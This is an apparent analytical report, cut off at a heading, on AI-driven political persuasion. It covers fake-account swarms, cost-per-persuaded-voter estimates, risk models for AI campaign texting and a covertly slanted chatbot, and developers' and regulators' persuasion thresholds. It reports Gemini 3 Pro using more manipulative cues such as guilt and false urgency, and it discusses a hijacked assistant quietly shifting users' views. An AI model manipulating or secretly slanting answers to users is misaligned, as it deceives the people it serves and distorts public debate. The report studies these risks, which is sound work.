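Independence matters when people's estimates are averaged. Suppose 100 people each estimate what percentage of their neighbors support a new law, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points in a random direction. Most of the errors cancel, so the average is typically off by only 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point. If one operator then adds 25 fake accounts that all give a figure 40 points too high, the average of the 125 answers is about 25 × 40 ÷ 125 = 8 points too high. A reader who takes the accounts for 25 separate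 people has no reason to discount them.

Schroeder and colleagues describe other possible harms. Swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, fill the web with text that later models are trained on, or spread doubt about courts and election officials. Some operators might welcome exposure, because the news that much of an online debate was fake could damage trust as much as the fakes themselves.

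All this is theory so far, and Schroeder and colleagues call the routes conditional. Their use of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions, is one weak point. They see it partly as an illustration of how slow and costly human operators are, limits that AI could remove. But if the campaign failed because it mostly reached committed partisans, producing more posts faster would not have helped, and a swarm would have to get into communities the Russians never reached.

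Evidence on two questions would help, and the first is whether AI swarms exist. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, recommends checking for signs of persistence, coordination, adaptation and division of labor, and examining how humans and AI work together. It calls a hybrid the most plausible near-term threat, with AI supplying scale and people supplying cultural knowledge and judgment. The operations OpenAI exposed in 2026 fit that description, since their staff still typed the prompts and the group with the widest reach relied on local employees. However, a swarm running on downloaded models would leave no record at OpenAI.

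The other question is whether fake agreement changes minds. Researchers could put volunteers in online discussions, randomly vary how many of the other accounts are AI, and then ask the volunteers how popular they think each view is and what they believe themselves. Asking again after revealing the fake accounts would show whether the impression of popularity persists. Schroeder and colleagues propose simulations in which AI agents fill an artificial social network. These could test software for detecting swarms, but they are a poor guide to public opinion because the simulated public would also be AI.

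Some objections to claims about AI persuasion also apply here. Simon argues that attention is scarcer than persuasion, so a thousand accounts may end up talking mostly to each other. Stray and colleagues cite growing evidence that most social media users seldom encounter misleading content. These objections are weaker against fake agreement than against fake arguments, because a glance at the replies can give a reader the impression that everyone supports something. But somebody still has to see the replies, and most known covert operations have small audiences.

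### How AI might improve public debate

Chatbots could also leave people better informed. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10% of people worldwide used chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7%. It suggests that chatbots can make complicated subjects easier to follow and introduce people to a wider range of views, but could also reinforce what they already believe. Only 4% of users regularly click through to the sources, so most would not notice an error. Chatbots have also reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories through conversation, though those chatbots had instructions to do so.

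There is more direct evidence that chatbots can soften partisan dislike. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. One study measured how much people dislike talking to the other side by offering them a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration and time spent thinking about their own death. The typical participant would accept 9.7 minutes of thinking about death to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid a chatbot playing one.

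In another study, Democrats who spent ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican rated Republicans 29 out of 100, while those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot rated them 17. A five-minute version also affected behavior. After it, 67% of participants chose a real conversation with someone from the other party over contemplating death, compared with 61% in the control group.

The chatbots misrepresented the people they simulated. On environmental questions, the simulated Republican was less pro-environment than real Republicans, scoring 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with their average of 3.7. It still improved Democrats' knowledge of Republicans' views because Democrats' own guesses were further off. Where people already understand their opponents well, a similar caricature could make their guesses less accurate.

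Most of the warmth was gone within a week. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the reductions in polarization had also disappeared when participants answered again at least a month later. Human-designed methods do little better. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined 77 treatments and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. Olson (2025) reports in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* that the researchers consider real dialogue the most effective tool but difficult to scale.

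Chatbots would make the conversations easy to repeat, but people would have to keep choosing to have them. A platform can leave a changed feed ranking in place for years, and its users don't have to do anything extra. The 1.5-point shift from Stray and colleagues' rankings may therefore be more useful than a larger shift from a single conversation.

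## Building estimates of harm from measured effects

If a campaign used AI to text a million voters, measured rates suggest that about 41 would change their minds and still hold the new view a month later. If a chatbot quietly slanted its conversations with 2.5 million users, it could change about 25,000 answers to a policy question. Neither number is a count of votes, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from how many people each system reaches.

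### What one persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues carried the calculation from survey experiments through to dollars in their framework for persuasion risk, which the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published in 2026. Chen and colleagues split persuasion into two steps: exposure, in which a voter receives a message, and acceptance, in which the message changes the voter's mind. The cost then follows from one division:

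cost per persuaded voter = cost of exposing one person ÷ share of exposed people who change their minds

They measured acceptance in two experiments. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, and others heard the same case from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot introduced itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, which made no detectable difference. Both the video and the chatbot initially raised support by about 13 percentage points. In a survey five weeks later, the effect of each was about 5 points.

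Campaign ads rarely last three minutes, so the second experiment used ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It included 5,267 participants, used a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and covered three issues: tuition, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage. The chatbot again did no better than the ads. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed the same starting effect for both methods in their cost calculation, 5 lasting changes per hundred people exposed.

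People at home pay less attention to an ad than survey participants do, so the researchers cut their estimate of the ad's effect to 1% of its survey value, or 0.05 changes per hundred viewers. Campaign practitioners told them that a thousand views of an unskippable YouTube ad cost about $50 in the 2024 election. That is 5 cents per view, or $100 per persuaded voter ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

For the chatbot, they went out and recruited people, or priced what recruiting them would cost.

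| Recruitment method | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey panel | Priced, not run as a campaign | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The journal version gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

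Computing accounts for only about 5 cents of the cost of each conversation. An estimate that included computing but not the cost of getting voters' attention would come to $1 per persuaded voter ($0.05 ÷ 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation) instead of $74. Cheaper models would save a campaign little, since even free computing would only reduce the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73.

In 2026 tests, Chen and colleagues found that newer, more persuasive chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points. If the same share of that effect lasted five weeks, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $31 and $48.

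### Is the chatbot really cheaper?

The comparison with $100 depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that 100% of the chatbot's survey effect would carry over to real life, but only 1% of the ad's. The 1% was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The median answer was 14% and the highest was 60%.

At the median, an ad keeps 14% of its survey effect and costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. Ads are cheaper than the chatbot as long as they keep more than about 2% of their survey effect. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

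The discount for a chatbot should probably be smaller than for an ad, since people who choose to chat are paying attention. But it can't be zero, because the researchers found by comparing transcripts that Prolific's paid participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

Chen and colleagues state these assumptions and call the calculation a bounding exercise. It is best read as a limit on how much cheaper than advertising those chatbots could have been. Hedrih's article gives the two prices without the 1% figure, so a reader could easily conclude that Chen and colleagues had shown the chatbot to be cheaper than advertising.

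They also judged that traditional methods are much easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid invitation and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages, about the same as the reply rate for campaign texts. If the invitation reached 130 million adults, the chatbot would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and would persuade about 21,000.

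Per person reached, those last two figures are almost equal, at 4.4 and 5 in every 10,000. With the harshest discount, the argument that advertising can persuade more people therefore depends on practical differences. Viewers don't have to agree to take part, and a campaign can buy another month of ads, whereas it may soon run out of people willing to chat with a political bot. With the median discount the argument is far stronger, because the same month of ads would persuade about 294,000 people.

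### Texting a million voters

A simple risk model for campaign texting follows the same logic. Each input below comes from a study or a campaign's count, except the number of voters contacted, which is invented.

| Step | Value | Basis | People remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | – | Assumption | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | One midterm campaign's report | 17,000 |
| Stay in the conversation | 15% | Midpoint of a texting firm's 10% to 20% | 2,550 |
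| Change their candidate preference | 4% | Election experiment in the US | 102 |
| Still hold the new view a month later | 40% | British follow-up surveys | 41 |

A partner at Vector Political gave Javaid the firm's figure of 10% to 20%, which refers to people who exchange ten or more texts. The 4% is a share of people, not points on a scale. The Spokesman-Review reports that 1 in 25 American participants in the experiment by Lin and colleagues moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting that candidate.

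Multiplying these numbers requires assuming that voters who keep texting are as persuadable as paid volunteers, that an exchange of texts works as well as a six-minute chat, and that changes in American views of a candidate fade at the same rate as changes in British views of a policy. It also requires assuming that none of the 41 would have changed their minds anyway. The calculation leaves out anyone who read the first text without replying, left after two messages, came to support the other side because the texts annoyed them, or was persuaded by a voter whom the texts had persuaded.

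The total leaves out early leavers, who would raise it, and annoyed voters, who would lower it. Openness about the campaign's aims would probably lower it too, as it did in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which presented its chatbot as campaign outreach.

### A slanted assistant

Suppose instead that a company, or someone who has gained control of its chatbot, slants the chatbot's answers on one policy. It has 2.5 million American users, and the slant moves one person in a hundred on a yes/no question about the policy, as in Kalla's eight-week field experiment:

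2,500,000 × 0.01 = 25,000 changed answers

This calculation has fewer steps than the first one but depends on equally strong assumptions. The assumptions are that every user receives the slanted version for about eight weeks, that the policy comes up as often as it did for Kalla's participants, and that nobody notices and exposes the slant. The effect must also be real, although chance could explain all of it.

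The number of political questions people ask gives a rough check on the total of 25,000. About half of American adults use chatbots, so 2.5 million users would be about 2% of American chatbot users. If they also asked 2% of the 650,000 weekly political questions in the estimate that NOTUS reported, they would ask about 100,000 in eight weeks, on all subjects. The slanted assistant would then have to change one answer for every four political questions, which is hard to believe. Either 25,000 is too high, or people discuss policy with chatbots much more than that estimate suggests, perhaps in conversations about wages or rent that nobody would label political.

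Fewer votes than answers would change, because some of the 25,000 people would not vote and most of the rest would choose a candidate for other reasons. If 60% voted and 2% of those switched candidates over this one policy, 300 votes would change. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the second. The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues does not provide a conversion rate that can safely be used here.

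The 41 voters in the texting example have changed which candidate they say they support, which is closer to a vote. At the same 60% turnout, they would cast about 25 changed votes. The assistant's lead would shrink from a factor of 600 to a factor of 12.

### Why reach matters more than skill

Each total is the number of people who hear the argument multiplied by the share of them it changes. In the texting campaign, 2,550 people have a real conversation and 1.6% of them show a lasting change. The assistant talks to 2.5 million people and changes 1% of them. It persuades a smaller share but reaches 980 times as many people, so its total is about 600 times as large.

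Even if every voter who stayed in the text conversation changed sides for good, the campaign would gain only 2,550 people, a tenth of the assistant's total. This is an extreme case of the pattern described in Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*.

Progress in AI would therefore change the texting estimate less than a better way of getting replies. The trend that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted in 2025 predicts that a model trained with a hundred times more computing power would move opinions by an extra 3.2 points on a 0–100 scale. Added to the 11.8 points of the best ordinary model they tested, that is an increase of 27%. If the share of voters persuaded rose in proportion, the campaign would gain 52 people instead of 41. Doubling the reply rate would give it 82. (New training methods could beat the trend.)

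Whether anyone deploys the system matters even more. AI texting is already a business. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, told Javaid that it aimed to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026. If 100 campaigns each contacted a million voters, at 41 people per campaign, the total would be about 4,100 people spread over many contests.

No one knows how likely the slanted assistant is to be deployed. If the chance is about 1 in 600, its expected total equals that of a single texting campaign, so a person who thinks deployment is much likelier than that should worry more about the assistant than about the campaign. But an expected value describes this risk poorly, because the assistant would change either no answers or a great many. A 1% chance of 25,000 changed answers has an expected value of 250, though the actual number would never be 250.

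### How uncertainty multiplies

Each input to the texting model has a plausible range, and the ranges compound.

| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.9% | 1.7% | 5% | 5.6 |
| Stay | 10% | 15% | 20% | 2 |
| Persuaded | 1% | 4% | 10% | 10 |
| Still persuaded | 14% | 40% | 57% | 4.1 |
| Result, per million contacted | 1 person | 41 people | 570 people | about 450 |

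The low reply rate comes from counts that the sponsoring group gave Wisconsin Public Radio, and the high one is the low end of the range a vendor claims. The high persuasion figure, 10%, is the one The Spokesman-Review reports for Canada and Poland. The low one, 1%, is a judgment. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of ordinary campaign contact in a general election is zero, but using zero would make the whole product zero. For persistence, the low figure is the 14% of AI's effect that remained after five to ten months in the contests with expert persuaders, and the high figure is the 57% that remained after five weeks, measured on a five-point scale, in Chen and colleagues' first experiment.

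The range from 1 to 570 is wider than it should be, because all four inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and independent errors in a sum partly cancel. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the ratio between the top and bottom of the combined interval is:

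exp(√((ln 5.6)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 4.1)²)) ≈ 26

That gives an interval from about 5 to 140 people. Its geometric midpoint is 27, lower than the 41 obtained from the central values, because some of those values are closer to the high end of their ranges.

The same formula shows which input most needs further research. The persuaded share contributes about half of the combined uncertainty, the reply rate about a quarter, and the share who stay very little. Reach explains why a slanted assistant could matter more than a texting campaign, but measuring how many real voters change their minds would improve the texting estimate most.

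However, the inputs may not be independent. A campaign could get more replies by texting its own supporters, but they are already on its side, so the persuaded share would fall as the reply rate rose, and the errors would offset each other. If friendlier models made voters more likely both to reply and to be persuaded, the errors would reinforce each other and the interval would be too narrow.

No such interval is possible for the assistant, because Kalla's result is consistent with zero effect and a logarithmic range can't include zero. Allowing for chance error, the effect could be anywhere from zero to about three people in a hundred, or 0 to 75,000 changed answers among 2.5 million users. With ten times as many users, the upper figure would be 750,000.

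### Persuasion that replaces other persuasion

A campaign that spends money on chatbots has less to spend on something else. At Chen and colleagues' prices, $10,000 persuades between 135 and 208 voters if spent on chatbots and 100 if spent on ads, so switching to AI persuades between 35 and 108 more people. But if ads keep 14% of their survey effect, $10,000 of ads would persuade 1,400 voters, and switching to AI would persuade well over a thousand fewer.

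AI may also replace people. In the contests with professional canvassers, which were typed conversations about policy, the AI systems moved opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. If a campaign replaced its canvassers with AI and held the same number of conversations, the switch would add only those 5.9 points, less than half of AI's total effect. But AI also makes it affordable to hold conversations that no human would have held, and in those, AI's total effect is added.

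The harm also depends on what AI replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in that study that much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A campaign that replaced misleading leaflets with an accurate chatbot might persuade more voters while misleading fewer.

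The estimate also depends on what opponents do. If both sides text the same million voters with equally good systems, each gains 41 people and the result doesn't change. If one side texts a million and the other 800,000, the net gain is about 8. This net figure is much less certain than either side's total, since a small error in one total could reverse its sign. It also leaves out part of the harm. If both campaigns used deception, they would have deceived 74 people into changing their minds while barely changing the result.

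AI systems may also change what other people publish. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) mathematically models how people choose between an AI summary and content from producers who decide strategically what to publish. In the model, the AI gives its users more balanced information, but the competition can push producers toward more polarized content. This result is theoretical and isn't based on measurements of real publishers. If it is right, a test of the AI's own answers could find them perfectly fair even as the information the public receives overall became more one-sided.

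### When one model advises millions

Opposing influences cancel only if they come from separate sources. Suppose 2.5 million people take advice from 1,000 advisers with 2,500 followers each. Each adviser moves 1% of their followers, or 25 people, and is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others. Most of the influence cancels, and the typical net shift is 25 × √1,000, or about 790 people. If all 2.5 million people instead used a single assistant that moved 1% of them, it would move 25,000 people in one direction.

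A partial link between advisers is enough to bring back much of the effect. If the correlation between any two advisers' slants is 0.1, perhaps because many of them use related models, the typical net shift becomes:

25,000 × √(0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 7,900

That is ten times the figure for independent advisers. The number of chatbots on the market is therefore a poor measure of safety if they have similar biases.

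Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern about the companies that supply the models. Even if two rival campaigns have equal access to the best system and their efforts appear to cancel out, the supplier can still favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Chen and colleagues (2026) worry about outsiders who gain control of an assistant that people already trust.

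The sceptical *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) expects that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale. Yet it lists among AI's largest likely effects on politics the risk that states controlling AI development will build their preferred narratives into the technology. An authoritarian government can also restrict the alternatives, which no campaign can do.

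### Experts, forecasts and upper bounds

When nobody has measured a step, researchers can ask experts to estimate it. Chen and colleagues did this for the step from an ad's effect in a survey to its effect on people at home. The estimates were useful mainly because they varied so much. The highest was 60 times the lowest, which shows how little is known about this step, and reporting only the median would have hidden that. The experts may also make the same mistakes as each other, since earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages persuade people.

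A better survey would first ask the experts to predict the results of completed but unpublished experiments, and give more weight to those who predicted accurately. It would also ask about chatbots. The 12 experts gave a discount only for YouTube ads, so the 100% figure for the chatbot is not based on expert judgment.

Simulated people are a more doubtful substitute for missing data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test in which models try to change the opinion of a voter played by another model, o4-mini. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time. Using 50% instead of 4% would raise the texting estimate from 41 people to 510. But the 50% comes from tests on o4-mini, which has no party loyalty and can't ignore a text message. The test may help rank models, though it can't be used to estimate how many voters would change their minds.

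Forecasts can supply estimates of deployment and reach, as long as someone will eventually be able to check the answer. "How many American voters will receive AI-written campaign texts in 2028?" is a good question for forecasters, because campaigns and phone companies will have records. Forecasters could never be scored on "Will AI decide the 2028 election?", because no one can observe which votes AI changed. A 7% probability for such an event would only express an opinion, even though it would look like a measurement. The prediction in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is also hard to test, because it sets no threshold for a change "at scale".

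Upper bounds need less guesswork. In Wisconsin, just over 10,000 people answered the chatbot's texts. If all of them had switched from the other candidate, the margin would have changed by about 20,000 votes, so the conversations can't have had a larger direct effect than that. This bound is far above any realistic estimate, and it leaves out people who read the first text without answering and anyone the respondents talked to afterward. But it depends on a count rather than a theory of persuasion, so it will still hold when models become more persuasive.

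A chatbot with millions of users has no such ceiling, because nearly everyone has already replied. Its upper bound must be based on the size of the effect. The top of the range, 75,000 changed answers, is calculated as if the effect on every topic were the same as on the one economic policy in Kalla's experiment. A slant on a war or a candidate, or one that lasted for years, could change more answers than that.

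## How developers and regulators assess persuasion risk

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can know how many opinions it will change. OpenAI no longer counts persuasion among the dangers that can hold up a release under its main safety framework, while Google DeepMind tests its models on volunteers to check whether they reach a threshold for harmful manipulation. The EU expects developers of the most advanced models to assess manipulation but lets them choose their own thresholds. An effect size from an experiment can serve as an early warning, but assessing the risk also requires information about who uses the model and for what.

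### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI rated its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories, including persuasion. The company could not release a model that still rated above "medium" with safeguards in place.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* but kept tracking biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The company said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of persuasion's risks need society-wide solutions.

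Severity is probably the main obstacle to including persuasion among the risks OpenAI tracks. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A covert campaign could swing an election without causing either. Evaluators can measure a model's ability to persuade, but not the resulting harm to an election.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (a set of rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures deal with how people use a model, so they apply mostly after its release. OpenAI treats the risk of cyberattacks much more strictly, through a process that no persuasion test can trigger. It concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and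 announced this one day later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a "research category". OpenAI uses that category for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria, and it is still developing tests for them. Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger than Krishna's, because OpenAI can reasonably focus on how its models are used, given how much reach matters, but could have kept testing each new model's persuasiveness as well.

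### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, enough that severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. The company calls this level exploratory.

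Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to warn the company before a model gets there. The process then works as follows:

1. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.
2. The plan usually includes safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead raise the alert threshold.
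3. If the model reaches the critical level, the company releases it only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. That decision requires a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough to release.

When judging the remaining risk, the company may consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning could justify accepting a lot of persuasion risk, since even a small, freely downloadable model could be made about as persuasive as GPT-4o in the British experiments.

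Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot with instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read cards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers compared changes in belief and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, and neither came near the alert threshold.

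The test was too small to show that the models were equally persuasive. The chatbot group had 421 people. If half of them talked to each model and about 40% changed their beliefs, the researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 13 percentage points or more between the models.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The ratio compares people who used the chatbot with people who read cards. It is the odds of belief change in the first group divided by the odds in the second, where odds are the share of people who changed their beliefs divided by the share who didn't. The same ratio can reflect gaps of different sizes. If 20% of the card readers changed their beliefs, a ratio of 3.6 means that 47% of the chatbot users did, a gap of 27 percentage points. If only 5% of the card readers changed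 theirs, 16% of the chatbot users did, a gap of 11 points. The company reported that 3.6 was below the alert threshold but did not give the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came.

The results may not apply to other countries either, so a model that stays below a threshold in the UK could exceed it in India. In the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, which covered policy, finance and health, results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit money or sign up for something in the policy and health conversations, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

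Google DeepMind doesn't repeat the manipulation test for every model. For *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), it relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro because it judged the new model not materially more capable in the areas its framework covers. It bases such judgments partly on a model's size and general benchmark scores. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these are poor guides to persuasiveness when they compared two versions of GPT-4o. A short persuasion test after each major round of training would be safer.

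### Ability and tendency

A model's ability to manipulate people is different from its tendency to try. Google DeepMind measures the tendency by having a language model check a chatbot's replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, including when it was told only to help a simulated user reach a decision. The company found no sign that using more cues made it more effective. Gemini 3 Pro might therefore have exceeded a limit on manipulative cues, although it stayed within a limit on changes of opinion.

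The company bases its critical level mainly on how effective the model is at manipulating people, because the level concerns deliberate misuse. That makes sense, since someone who wants to manipulate people can tell the model to do it. For ordinary users, the model's tendency to manipulate matters more, because nobody has asked the chatbot to manipulate them. Simulated users are an imperfect way to measure this tendency, because Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in real ones.

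*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, measures how often models agree to argue for a position. In August 2025, four leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did so almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on clearly harmful ones. Newer GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse. This kind of test is cheap to run and shows whether safeguards work, but not whether the arguments would convince anyone.

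### A word game and a yellow line

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a much simpler test, a game called MakeMeSay. One model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret word without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. The company concluded that the new model's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk.

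That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can be bad at the game and still persuade people. Grok 4 lost 87% of its games, yet it strongly raised belief in conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues. The game may measure a narrow kind of trickery, but it's a poor basis for dismissing the risk from political arguments.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses two thresholds. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the red line should have its development or release suspended. In the laboratory's 2025 assessment, most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none crossed the red line.

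This system at least triggers a consequence before persuasion reaches the worst case. But the laboratory's test doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Most models have already crossed the threshold, so it does little to help developers decide which models need the most attention.

Anthropic has studied persuasion but has not made it a condition for release. In 2024 it published an experiment comparing arguments written by its models with those written by people. It also investigates misuse of its models, including influence operations. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it set no threshold for persuasion because it thought the capability was not understood well enough. Anthropic was more candid about the gap in the evidence than it would have been if it had set a confident threshold, but its decision meant that no particular result would oblige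 it to act.

### What the EU asks for

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for the most advanced models. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed only this chapter. The chapter requires signatories to assess manipulation, so OpenAI has to do so even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

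According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess it again. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization, notes that developers must also write scenarios showing how each risk could arise.

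The scenarios have an advantage over a test score because a developer has to consider who would use the model and how it would reach people. A developer could use the texting campaign and the slanted assistant from the previous section as scenarios and work out which numbers it lacks.

The Code lets developers set the thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample for companies that want to follow the Code. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. METR gives example risk tiers but notes that the Code does not prescribe them. If two companies got the same test result, one might therefore have to add safeguards while the other did not.

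METR's definition covers more than Google DeepMind's experiments do. Those experiments test a chatbot talking directly to one person, and Akbulut and colleagues say they did not assess models as tools for producing manipulative material. An operation that used a model to write thousands of fake comments would fall within METR's definition even if the model never talked to a voter.

The AI Act also bans some manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Since researchers can't ethically cause such harm in experiments, regulators would have to infer it from smaller effects or investigate a case after it has happened.

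The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence for governments. It concludes that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, and that its real-world use for manipulation is documented but not widespread. A government could use these conclusions to decide what to study or regulate, but it would have to set its own threshold because the report does not provide one.

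| Institution | What it assesses | Threshold for persuasion or manipulation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misuse of its products | None in its framework since April 2025 | Investigation and disruption of misuse |
| Google DeepMind | Mainly changes in belief and behavior, also manipulative cues | An exploratory critical level, with a lower alert threshold | A response plan, then a safety case before release |
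| xAI | Success in a word game between models | None given with the Grok 4.20 result | No added safeguards for manipulation |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Changes of opinion | A yellow line and a red line | Controlled release, then suspension |
| Anthropic | Persuasiveness in research, and misuse | None in its October 2024 policy | Investigation and disruption of misuse |
| EU Code of Practice | Likelihood and severity of harm | Set by each developer | More safeguards until the risk is acceptable |
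| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Published evidence | None | Governments decide |

### Can an effect size be a threshold?

A regulator could require extra safeguards for any model that moves opinions by more than 10 points on a 0–100 scale in one conversation. Developers could test for this before release, and other researchers could repeat the test. It would also reveal sudden jumps in effect size between models, which a count of past incidents can't do. These are good reasons to measure the effect size of every major model.

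A persuasion score would mean little without a fixed test procedure. A developer could pass by choosing presidential candidates as the topic, since opinions of them move less than opinions on policy. The instructions given to the model also affect the result, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-5. In a fair test, evaluators would fix the topics and the comparison group in advance, then try several sets of instructions and report the result for the most persuasive set.

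The regulator would also have to decide whether a model passes when the test is too imprecise to show which side of the 10-point threshold it is on. Suppose a model's true effect is 8 points and answers have an SD of 25. With 200 people in each group, a typical 95% interval would run from about 3 to 13 points, which includes the threshold. With 1,200 people in each group, it would run from about 6 to 10. If a model fails only when the whole interval is above 10, developers benefit from small, imprecise tests. For an early warning, it is better to pass a model only when the whole interval is below 10, which gives developers a reason to recruit more people.

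Persuasion has no obvious risk threshold, however. For some dangerous skills, the level of a human expert is a natural choice. AI has already passed that level in typed conversations about policy, though nobody has shown that this changed an election. An expert-level threshold would therefore apply to today's leading models, and researchers don't have the data on how harm varies with effect size that they would need to justify a higher one.

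Even a well-chosen number would leave out how many people a system reaches. Kalla's stealth chatbot had a small enough effect to pass any plausible test. The test would flag a more persuasive chatbot that texts voters, even though, by the previous section's estimates, a slanted assistant with the stealth chatbot's small effect could change far more answers.

An effect size also doesn't distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. One remedy is to test the same model twice, once with permission to deceive and once with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. When Costello and colleagues did roughly this with conspiracy theories, requiring GPT-4o to be truthful cut its effect by more than half. The difference between the two results roughly measures how much more persuasive a model is when it is allowed to deceive. This measure is incomplete because a model can also mislead people with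 true statements.

An effect size is therefore useful as an alert that a model needs a closer look, much as Google DeepMind uses it. It should not be the only basis for judging whether the model is safe.

### Looking beyond the experiment

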